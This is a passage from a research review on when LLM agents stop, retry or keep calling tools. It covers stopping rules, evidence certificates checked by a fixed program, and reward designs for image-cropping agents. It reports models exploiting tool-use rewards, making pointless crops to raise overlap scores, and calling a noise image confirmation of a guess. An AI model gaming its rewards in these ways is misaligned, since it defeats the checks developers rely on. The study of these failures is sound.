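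Mistaken beliefs explain only part of this behaviour. Qwen3-8B overestimated how likely it was to succeed if it continued. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where, by its own estimates, answering was the better choice, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

### Comparing decisions at the same step

An agent that stops calling tools may be responding to the number of steps it has taken rather than to the results. If a tool fails from the start, the fifth useless result comes at the fifth step, so an agent that always answers after five steps looks as if it were counting useless results.

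Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. Take an agent that has received four results. In one history it judged all four useless. In the other it judged the second one useful and the last two useless. An agent that keeps track of how long the tool has been failing should be more likely to stop in the first history, whereas an agent that follows the clock should be equally likely to stop in both. The researchers call the difference Δ:

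Δ = P(answer, if the agent judged every result useless) − P(answer, if it judged the last result useless but an earlier one useful)

Δ, pooled over decisions made after three to six results, was slightly negative for all four open models when they had no extra instructions. A negative value may be reasonable, because an agent that already has one useful result has more to base an answer on. A further analysis separated that effect from the length of the failing run. For the three small models, each additional result in a row that was judged useless lowered the probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02, so useless results had practically no influence on when these agents stopped.

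### Permission, deadlines and rules

The agents might have kept searching because nobody had told them they could stop, so Zhang and colleagues tried several instructions. Each cell below gives the share of questions the agent answered correctly, averaged over the six conditions, with Δ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
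| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Permission and a stated rule | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Enforced rule and a stated budget | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

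Allowing the models to answer from memory made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B stop calling tools sooner, even when more calls would have worked. In tests where the tools recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

Agents with a stated budget were told that they had eight actions, shown how many remained and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. On tools that always failed, Llama-3.1-8B then answered 215 of 300 questions, up from 4, and Qwen3-8B answered 235, up from 8. Qwen2.5-7B answered slightly more often. All three gave more than half of those answers with their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many calls on failing tools but were not right more often.

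The stated rule was a written instruction to stop after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Even showing the small models a running count of the results they had judged useless didn't make them stop when the count reached five.

Under the enforced rule, the harness counts how many times in a row the agent judges a tool result useless, and after five it leaves submitting an answer as the only available action. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the useful measure is accuracy. On tools that always failed, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no right answers to 38.0%, and Qwen3-8B from 0.7% to 15.3%. Averaged over all six conditions, the gain was between 2.6 and 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget did not delay the answers.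 When the useless signals were drawn at random, at each model's usual rate, the small models did 1.1 to 2.9 points worse, so the timing also contributed to the gain. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, with similar results.

The stated budget still matched or beat the enforced rule for some models. It helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than the rule did, because that model's main problem was answering too early, and a rule that acts only after five useless results can't prevent that. Waiting until the last action to answer loses nothing if calls are free and the deadline is known, but it wastes money or time if calls are paid or slow.

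An agent can do well even without following the evidence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in one test where the prompt gave it a budget and a penalty of 0.05 points per call. It answered 66.3% of 200 questions correctly, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule, and it gave an answer nearly every time, whether or not the tools had failed. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the earlier run with the enforced rule had some formatting errors that were fixed for this one.

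The threshold of five also suits this experiment because tools in its main conditions recovered after at most three failures. When the tools recovered only after five, the enforced rule stopped the agent just before the good results arrived, and Qwen3-8B's score fell from 41.0% to 19.7%. An agent inspecting images would need a different threshold. It would probably also need to judge something other than whether a result is useful or useless, since a blurred crop that narrows a character down to a 3 or an 8 doesn't fit either category.

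Some tests used results that were closer to ambiguous. In one, the failing tools returned paragraphs on the right topic without the needed facts. In another, they returned the right pages with those facts removed. The four open models labeled these results useless less consistently, 76% to 97% of the time. After labeling five results useless, they answered 2% to 23% of the time, so they still mostly kept searching.

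Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a slower backup search that always worked. When the main search failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%, and it got 5% of the questions right, compared with 50% when the main search worked. When the Qwen models switched, they usually did so after the first bad result, so they weren't waiting for evidence to build up either, though switching at once is sensible when a working alternative is available.

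Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if its tools had failed from the start than if they had failed only from the third result. With permanently failing tools, it answered on 69 of 100 questions without any prompting. In a separate run, the enforced rule took effect on 65 of these questions. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 had used up its budget on 29 of those 65. The rule raised its success rate with failing tools from 40% to 51%, but its average gain across the six conditions was too small to be statistically significant.

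### Stopping too early and searching too long

The same agent can stop too early on some questions and too late on others. When the tool always failed, Search-R1, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning, answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched to the end of its budget on 45%. Under the same condition, Qwen3-32B answered only 11% of questions in its ordinary mode and 97% with its reasoning mode switched on. But the reasoning mode also led it to answer too early. When the tools recovered after two failures, it had answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

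Stopping too early and searching too long may share a cause. If an agent doesn't base its decision to stop on its own assessment of the evidence, something else determines when it stops, such as a deadline or a habit of answering after one or two calls. The agent may then answer before it has enough evidence, or keep making calls after it does. Consistent with this, *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write user documentation, cites an earlier finding that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact.

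The idea that both mistakes have the same cause is an inference. Zhang and colleagues measured how stopping relates to judgment, but no experiment has made stopping depend on judgment and shown that both mistakes then disappear. The enforced rule tests this only partly, because it can end a search but can't extend one.

Of the image agents that received random crops, Mini-o3 fits this explanation better than DeepEyes. Mini-o3 often wrote that a crop was wrong and still ran out of calls, much like the search agents. DeepEyes answered after one crop, whatever it contained, and described an image of noise as confirming its guess. Its assessment may also have been wrong, in which case following it more closely would not have helped.

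Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, measured how often search agents answer too early or are too cautious. GPT-4.1-mini rated the search results for clarity and sufficiency separately, which distinguishes an ambiguous result from a clear but incomplete one. An agent answered too early if it never had evidence that was both clear and sufficient, and it was too cautious if it had such evidence and gave no answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered too early in 63.1% of runs and was too cautious in 3.0%. For four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 35.3% and 8.5%. Because the agents didn't rate the evidence themselves, the study shows whether they had adequate evidence when they stopped, but not whether they went against their own judgment.

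The closest parallel among agents that run code comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026). *Knowing When to Stop* tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, on software repairs that were blocked by an obstacle. In one case, the agent had to edit files in a folder it had no permission to change. The obstacles mostly caused loud failures, with plain error messages. For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what an agent had to see before it could know that it needed outside help. In the folder case, the agent had to have an edit refused, and then either check who owned the folder or try to change its permissions and be refused again.

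In runs with an obstacle that only outside help could remove, agents saw enough information to recognize this in 98.6% of cases, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs reached the 80-step limit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached the limit, while Kimi K2.5 did in most runs. Agents may not have understood the information they saw, so this is weaker evidence of a gap between judgment and action than the retrieval study provides.

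Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions for using it, cut the extra calls to 17.5 and the share of runs reaching the limit to 6.7%. Permission to answer from memory had a much smaller effect on the search agents. This may be because handing over is an acceptable way to end a task, while answering from memory still risks a wrong answer. The handover tool also led some agents to stop early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty repair even though the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls.

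An agent may also keep searching because it has already put work into a dead end. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports this effect in tests with small collections of synthetic documents, and reports that the longer transcript alone does not fully explain it.

### Requiring evidence before an agent finishes

A harness can also block an answer that lacks support. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination, which requires the agent to attach a certificate to its answer. A fixed program checks the certificate. If any check fails, the task stays open and the program gives the reason.

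The program checks the certificate against two records that the agent does not write. One is a contract, which lists the values the answer must contain, the entities and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. The other is a ledger with a receipt for each tool call. Each receipt records whether the call succeeded, what it covered, where the value came from, and hashes of the request and response (short codes computed from the data, which change if the data changes). For each required value, the certificate states the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produces it. It also identifies the task and includes hashes of the task description and the ledger, so it can't pass with a different task or an altered ledger.

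Suppose someone asks how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. One receipt shows $8,300 for March and another shows $9,500 for April. The agent's certificate states an increase of $1,200, cites both receipts and labels the calculation a difference. The program checks that both receipts exist, come from successful calls and cover the right shop and months. It then replays the calculation, 9,500 − 8,300, and compares the result with the stated value. If the agent had written $1,300 or cited the figure for May, the program would have rejected the certificate. The program can replay only a fixed list of operations, such as sums, ratios and rankings, and it never runs code that the agent has written.

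Liu first tested the checks on fixed records of 36 tasks, each with eight kinds of planted fault, such as a missing value, a receipt for the wrong entity or a number changed after retrieval. The method accepted none of the 288 faulty answers, while an agent controller's existing stopping check accepted 252. When Liu removed the replay step, the method accepted all 36 answers with a changed number.

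Liu's second test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a live agent do each task from two starting points, one with all the evidence it needed and one with some of it missing. From the incomplete starts, the agent finished without the evidence it needed in 0 of 66 runs with certificates and in 40 of 66 with the existing controller. A language model that read the whole transcript and judged whether the agent was done let it finish without that evidence in 18 of 66 runs, and wrongly held back 21 of 66 runs that had all their evidence.

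The certificates prevented unsupported answers more often than they led to supported ones. With the certificates, the agent finished with a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 with the controller. Those 97 included all 66 runs with complete starts and 31 of the 66 with incomplete starts. The other 35 ended without an accepted answer. Each run took about 0.9 more turns than with the controller and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

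These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Liu generated the tasks, which were lookups, totals and comparisons over made-up data, with tools that always behaved predictably. The main comparison covers only 22 of these tasks, and most of the planted faults were violations that the checks were designed to catch. For ordinary requests, someone would first have to write the contract, which is difficult when the user's question is open-ended.

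The certificate shows that an answer follows from the recorded evidence, but the evidence may be wrong. Liu states this limit and tested no images. The limit would matter a great deal for an agent that reads images. When Codex miscounted the beads and strands in a photograph, its formula turned the wrong counts into a wrong answer. Replay would reproduce that answer every time and accept it. Rerunning the image-processing code wouldn't help, since the same code on the same pixels would miss the same beads. A contract can require more than one receipt for a value, but two crops of the same blurred character would meet that requirement even though the model could misread both as an 8.

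## Does training reward checking the result, or only the final answer?

Agents learn their habits with tools partly through reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use an outcome-only reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the steps that led to it.

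Suppose a model tries four times to read the number plate, whose fourth character is really a 3. Two answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. GRPO, the algorithm used to train most of the image agents discussed here, turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average (0.5) and dividing by its standard deviation (also 0.5).

| Attempt | Crop | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
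|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The plate, read correctly | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| B | The pavement, followed by a guess | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| C | The plate, misread | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| D | None | 8 | 0 | −1 |

Training makes every step of A and B more likely, including B's crop of the pavement, and every step of C less likely, including its well-aimed crop.

Some of this evens out over many questions. If attempts that crop the plate are right 90% of the time and guesses are right 60% of the time, cropping gets a higher average reward and training will favour it. That advantage disappears when the model can answer from the original photograph, as it usually can on V*, because the reward is then the same whether or not the crop is useful.

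### The case against outcome-only rewards

After their experiments with swapped crops, Wang and colleagues proposed that rewarding only the final answer causes both the pointless tool calls and the badly timed ones. They argue that this training reinforces the habit of calling a tool whatever it returns, and doesn't penalise redundant or harmful steps on the way to a right answer. It also gives the same reward to an attempt that used its crop and one that ignored it, if both end correctly. They didn't train any models to test this, and said a proper test would need training runs that differ only in the reward.

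Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already made a similar argument in *CodeV* and pointed out another problem. Nearly every early attempt at a hard question fails, and a good crop followed by a wrong answer gets no reward, so training does little to reinforce good crops.

### What outcome-only training changes

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, followed two open models through training with an outcome-only reward and a real crop tool. Qwen3-VL-8B had used such a tool in earlier training and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. At 21 points in training, the researchers tested each model with the tool and without it, which let them split the improvement in two:

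change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without the tool + change in the gap between them

By the paper's measure, changes in the gap made up only 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest was general improvement that also appeared with the tool switched off. In tests without tools, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% accuracy after training without any tool and 63.6% after training with the tool.

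Ma and colleagues then divided the gap into questions that the models got right only with the tool and questions they got right only without it. The number they got right only without the tool fell steadily during training, while the number they got right only with it levelled off or also fell. A reward based only on the final answer should produce roughly this pattern, because it discourages calls that turn a right answer into a wrong one but does not penalise calls that change nothing.

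After training, there were still many questions where the model should have used the zoom tool and didn't. The researchers examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without tools, both before and after training, and still got wrong when it had the tool. In a sample of 100 where it didn't call the tool, they judged that it should have in 82. Of the 99 failures where it did call the tool, the crop missed the target in 52. In another 37, the crop showed the right region but the model still answered wrongly. In the other 10, the target was still too small, ambiguous or otherwise difficult after zooming. These are the model's most persistent failures, so the proportions don't describe its ordinary behaviour.

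### Changing only the reward

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the matched comparison needed to test the hypothesis in *When Should a VLM Look?*. Every run started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had already learned to crop images by imitating Mini-o3's trajectories. The runs used the same questions and training budget, with at most six crops per question.

The researchers called a crop "needed" if it raised the probability of the right answer compared with answering immediately, and "used" if it raised that probability compared with random patches of the same photograph. They called a call "spurious" if it failed either test or passed by too small a margin.

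Their own reward, CounterCredit, gives one point for a right answer. If the answer is right, each call that was both needed and used adds a bonus. Every other call subtracts 0.05. In the number-plate example, attempt A would score more than 1 if its crop passed both tests, B would score 0.95, C would score −0.05 and D would score 0. Six penalties add up to 0.3, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

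For comparison, they also trained a model with a reward based on *TACO* (2026), which scores a tool call by whether the answer was correct before and after it. *TACO* acknowledges that this doesn't isolate the effect of the image, because the model also does more reasoning after the call.

| Training | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Accuracy on V* | Calls per question on V* | Spurious calls on V* |
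|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 65.0% | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Outcome-only reward | 68.9% | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Before-and-after reward | 71.6% | 85.1% | 2.45 | 62.9% |
| CounterCredit | 76.1% | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Before reinforcement learning began, 88.2% of calls were already spurious, so the outcome-only reward did not create the spurious calls here. It reduced the number of calls but did little to improve the ones that remained. Multiplying the columns gives about 0.32 useful calls per question at the start and 0.33 after outcome-only training, compared with 1.22 after CounterCredit. The hypothesis therefore holds in a weaker form, that rewarding only the answer does not teach a model to make useful calls.

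CounterCredit has an unfair advantage in the last column, since it was trained on the same two tests that define a spurious call. A separate check measured accuracy when the model had to answer straight after its first crop. The CounterCredit model's accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher with the real crop than without it, and 11.0 points higher than with a random patch. For the outcome-only model, the differences were −1.1 and 1.7 points. The two models therefore do behave differently, though each alternative reward had only one training run, on one small model with one tool.

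Both the bonus and the penalty mattered. Without the penalty, the model made 2.70 calls per question, and 48.7% of them were spurious. It made 1.35 calls per question without the bonus, but 62.2% of them were spurious. A penalty alone teaches a model to make fewer calls, which may remove useful checks as well as pointless ones.

Factors besides the reward also matter. Mini-o3 was trained with an outcome-only reward, and Peng and colleagues classed only 40.7% of its calls on V* as spurious, but its preparation and limit on calls were different. The choice of training questions may matter too. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the outcome-only reward but selects questions where a tool's result changes whether the model answers correctly. Looking and guessing earn different rewards on average on such questions, so an outcome-only reward can favor looking.

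### Paying for tool use

Rewarding only the final answer can also lead a model to stop using tools. When Hou and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, a model that wrote image-processing code gradually moved towards reasoning in text alone. Developers sometimes add a bonus for tool use to prevent this.

DeepEyes had a bonus of this kind. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

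reward = answer score + format score + 1 if the answer is right and the model called a tool at least once

Under this rule, attempt B earns the full bonus for its crop of the pavement, because the bonus requires only one tool call and doesn't depend on what the call returns. This matches how DeepEyes tends to answer after a single crop, whatever the crop showed. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained a model with the same bonus and found that tool calls rose rapidly, but that raising tool use to 100% improved accuracy only marginally.

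A smaller bonus had a similar effect. When Ma and colleagues added 0.1 points for a right answer with a tool call, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often, whether or not it could answer the question without it. The model corrected more errors but also turned more right answers into wrong ones. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

Hou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a model that had not first learned to use code by imitation. The model exploited the tool reward when it was easy to get, but avoided code entirely once they added penalties.

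Rewarding an agent for using the correct tool, rather than any tool, can still lead to unnecessary tool calls. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called CodeVision on pictures that were often rotated or flipped. They rewarded it for using the operations each picture needed and for crops that overlapped more closely with the target. In one case, a version trained without penalties correctly turned a picture upright, then kept calling rotation tools until it had spoiled the picture and failed the task. The researchers also saw agents keep cropping to improve the overlap score after they had found the answer.

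They added three penalties to stop this:

- The agent loses points if it makes more than one call beyond the number required.
- It loses points for a right answer if its crop barely overlaps the target.
- It loses points for rotating or flipping a picture that needs no correction.

The seven-billion-parameter version of CodeVision scored 83.7% on V* when trained with these penalties and 71.2% without them. The original model scored 74.6% before any of this training, so rewarding the right operations without limiting their use made it worse on this test. This fix needs training data that lists the required operations and marks the target in each picture, which is rarely available for ordinary photographs.

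### Rewarding crops that show the target

CodeV replaces those labels with a judge, a second model that looks at each crop. Hou and colleagues first used a judge to measure existing agents. They showed GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly contained any object the question mentioned. If at least one crop did, they called the tool use "faithful". DeepEyes used the tool faithfully on 57% of the V* questions it answered correctly, and Pixel Reasoner did so on 43% of the ones it answered correctly.

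Their training method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), turns a similar judgement into a reward:

reward = *a* × answer score + *b* × average score of the tool results

The weight *b* is smaller than *a*, so accuracy still matters most. The judge during training is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which sees the question and the crop but not the agent's reasoning or code. It is told to give 1 for a crop that clearly shows at least one relevant object, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.25 for no match, and a negative score for obvious misuse, such as loading and saving an image without changing it. On tasks that don't require searching an image, good calls earn almost nothing, so the agent has little reason to make unnecessary ones.

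Training the same starting model with TAPO gave a score of 84.8% on V*, compared with 82.7% for an accuracy-only reward. The averages across all the perception benchmarks were 69.7% and 67.5%. The gains in faithfulness over earlier agents were much larger. CodeV answered correctly and had the target in at least one crop on 68.0% of all V* questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. On HR-Bench 8K, which has much larger images, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly but met both conditions on only 13.3%.

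In the table below, the faithfulness measure comes from Hou and colleagues, and the other three measures come from Peng and colleagues' tests of the same agents on V*.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per question | Right answer with target in a crop | Spurious calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 0.91 | 49.7% | 87.4% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 83.8% | 0.95 | 34.1% | 68.1% |
| Thyme | 83.8% | 0.14 | 7.0% | 36.1% |
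| CodeV | 84.8% | 1.84 | 68.0% | 52.4% |

The four agents score within one point of each other on accuracy but differ widely on every other measure. Pixel Reasoner found the target less often than DeepEyes, but a smaller share of its calls were spurious. Thyme's low share of spurious calls means little, because it rarely called a tool.

CodeV finds the target most often, but about half of its calls are still spurious. To test whether the models used their crops, Hou and colleagues replaced them with random ones on V*. CodeV changed its later tool calls on 44.5% of questions, while DeepEyes did so on 0.5%. CodeV's final answer changed on 8.9% of questions, compared with 5.2% for DeepEyes. CodeV had learned to respond to a bad crop by trying something else, but it could often reach the same answer from the original photograph.

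### Letting the model judge its own crops

*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own model as the judge. After each tool call, the model receives a separate prompt with only the question and the processed image, and outputs a verdict on whether the image helps and why. The agent always gets the verdict, but gets the image only if the verdict is that it helps. A negative verdict may explain that the crop missed the target, which may lead the agent to make a better one.

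The same verdicts determine the tool reward:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

An agent that makes three calls, of which one crashes and one misses the target, gets a tool reward of one third, which counts a fifth as much as a right answer. The agent gets this reward even when its final answer is wrong, so attempt C could be rewarded for cropping the plate. When the researchers rewarded only right answers, working code got no more reward than broken code on questions the agent couldn't answer. The share of calls that failed to run peaked at about 18%, and the agent then almost stopped using tools.

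The researchers removed the verdicts and the reward one at a time to separate their effects. Accuracy is the average over V* and the two HR-Bench tests. Faithfulness is the share of correct answers with processed images for which a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged at least one of those images helpful. The faithfulness measure includes images the agent had rejected, so the agent couldn't raise its score by hiding them.

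| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness on V* | Faithfulness on HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FaithEyes | 79.4% | 86.7% | 53.1% |
| Without verdicts in the transcript | 77.8% | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| Without scaling the reward by helpful calls | 78.1% | 75.5% | 9.8% |
| Without either | 76.1% | 72.2% | 4.6% |

On the largest images, faithfulness fell from 53.1% to 4.6% when both parts were missing, but average accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. An agent can evidently make far fewer well-aimed crops and still answer nearly as many questions correctly.

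FaithEyes made 0.9 tool calls per question on V*, compared with 1.3 for CodeV in the same tests. But call counts are hard to compare between papers. For CodeV on HR-Bench 4K, Wang, Xing and colleagues report 3.2 calls per question, while Peng and colleagues report 0.43. For Thyme on V*, they report 1.0 and 0.14, respectively. The two groups may have counted calls differently or used different settings.

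### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

A model that mistakes a shop sign for a number plate while choosing a crop may make the same mistake when it judges the crop, because a separate prompt doesn't change its vision. Wang, Xing and colleagues tested part of this problem by using a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the judge during training. Faithfulness rose by only 1.6 to 3.1 points and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the small model could usually tell whether a crop helped.

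That comparison isn't fully independent. Qwen3-VL-235B also measured the final faithfulness and wrote the explanations from which FaithEyes learned to judge, so its blind spots may affect all three roles. Having people label a sample of the crops would be a better test.

Peng and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with each crop's effect on the answer. In their starting model's trajectories on V*, 11.8% of all calls were both needed and used. The share was 12.8% among calls that an outcome-only reward would reinforce, 21.0% among calls approved by a judge like CodeV's, and 14.7% among calls the model approved itself, as in FaithEyes. Self-judgement was therefore only slightly better than choosing every call that preceded a right answer. The test somewhat disadvantaged FaithEyes, because the starting model had not received FaithEyes' training in judging. But even a perfect judge of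 whether the target is visible in the crop would approve many unnecessary crops, since the target may be just as clear in the original photograph.

A judge that only checks whether the crop contains the target would also approve crops that the model goes on to misread. In the stubborn failures that Ma and colleagues labelled, 47 of the 99 attempts that included a tool call cropped the right region but still ended in a wrong answer.

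This reward can discourage an agent from checking an ambiguous result. Wang, Xing and colleagues taught their judge not to reject a precise crop of a small object for being unclear, because the tool didn't cause the original photograph's low resolution. A crop of the number plate that leaves both 3 and 8 plausible could therefore count as helpful, and that one call would earn the maximum tool reward. If the agent crops again and the judge finds the second image unhelpful, the share of helpful calls drops from 1 to one half, which lowers the reward by 0.1 points. In that case, looking again increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

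CounterCredit handles this case better because a second crop earns a bonus if it raises the probability of the right character enough, regardless of how relevant the first crop was. But if no crop can distinguish the two characters, its reward still favours guessing. A guess between 3 and 8 with even odds earns half a point on average, before any penalties for tool calls, while answering that the character could be either would normally be marked wrong and earn nothing. The answer scores in CodeV and FaithEyes create the same incentive.

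## When an agent tries again, does it change what matters?

If an agent crops the number plate twice with the same coordinates, it gets the same pixels both times. A retry can help only if it changes whatever made the first call fail or return an unclear result.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *LiteCoder-Terminal* when they built a training set for agents that work through text commands. They used a language model to discard trajectories in which the agent responded to an error by repeating the same command or by making tiny changes to the syntax without changing its approach. The model kept trajectories in which the agent worked out the cause and switched to another tool or strategy.

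In the number plate example, the agent repeats itself exactly if it makes the same crop at the same enlargement. It changes a detail if it raises the contrast slightly or moves the crop by a few pixels. It changes its approach if it compares the character with blurred drawings of a 3 and an 8, or looks for the number in a second photograph.

For images, a small change to the code is sometimes the right one. Resizing a picture to reveal hidden text, or cropping from the original file instead of a shrunken copy, may alter just one argument. The change only needs to address the cause of the problem. Even an exact repeat can be right, for example when an online tool was briefly unavailable.

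In some set-ups, agents often repeat exactly the same call. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered questions from text and databases. When it planned one step at a time, it made the same call with identical arguments at least twice in 30% to 45% of tasks, often after a failed or empty result. When it planned further ahead, it did so in 1.9% of tasks on one set of questions and 5.9% on another.

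*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes an agent that kept changing the wrong detail when it retried a search. Qwen 3.6 27B had been finding files with a search tool that stopped working partway through the test and began to return empty lists. The model kept trying new file patterns, reasoning that the name might have a numeric suffix. An empty list could mean either that the pattern was wrong or that the tool no longer worked, and new patterns tested only the first explanation. The model could have tested the second by searching again for a file it had already found.

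*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on command-line tasks they could already solve, after changing something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. Every task could still be solved another way. On the main set, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok 4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. The two models therefore differed mainly in how often they worked out the cause of a problem they had noticed. GPT-5.5 also labelled the attempts, so ideally people would check a sample of its labels.

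### How a failed call can encourage a repeat

After a failure, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the transcript. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record makes a model less likely to write the same call again. Let *a* be the failed call, *C* the transcript before it and *o* the error message. The corrective gain is:

*G* = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

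The gain is positive when the record makes the model less likely to repeat a command, and negative when it makes a repeat more likely. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a particular crop command at first, and a 4% chance of writing it again after it fails. The gain is ln 0.01 − ln 0.04, or about −1.39.

To find out which part of the record is responsible, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, *n*, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This gives two effects, which add up to −*G*:

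- effect of the call's text = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log P(*a* | *C*)
- effect of the error message = log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)

Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of repeating the crop command after the neutral reply. The call's text then contributes ln 3, or 1.10, and the error message contributes ln (4/3), or 0.29.

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools, and three of them on repairing short programs. The gain was negative for every model. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, which suggests that these models were mostly copying text from their context.

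Clearer error messages therefore helped little. Even a message that named the right argument had no measurable effect on the office tasks, and a message that quoted the failed call made the agent slightly more likely to repeat it. In program repair, the error message steered the models away from the faulty code, but their tendency to copy that code had a much larger effect.

### Four remedies for repeated calls

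Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the six models, work freely on 24 office tasks under different harnesses. One harness replaced each failed call with a short description of the failure, such as "an argument was badly formatted". Another blocked the model from writing the same text again. A third added an instruction not to repeat failed calls, and a fourth deleted the failed attempt from the transcript.

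| Harness | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Failed text blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and blocking | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt led to by far the most repeats because it restored the transcript that had led to the mistake. The model always produced the most likely next word, so it tended to make the same mistake again. Adding some randomness to the word selection would probably reduce the repeats.

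Blocking was the most reliable single way to prevent repeats, but it didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run with the standard transcript, the model made the same faulty file-writing call five times in a row. With blocking, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which didn't address the cause of the error.

The instruction raised the number of solved tasks, but its effect on repeated calls was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the earlier test, it barely changed the probability of repeating a call. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general, but 24 tasks with one very small model are not enough to tell.

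### Do larger models have the same problem?

Larger models mostly don't have this tendency. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) computed the corrective gain for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It averaged +0.45 per token (roughly a word fragment) in the smaller group and +0.52 in the larger. The figure for Gumaan's models was about −1.03. The record still made a repeat more likely in about 12% of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

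Many of these larger models instead failed to retry when they should have. After a temporary error, when the same call would probably work, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the error message identified a value to change, the same five corrected the call in 2% to 80% of cases.

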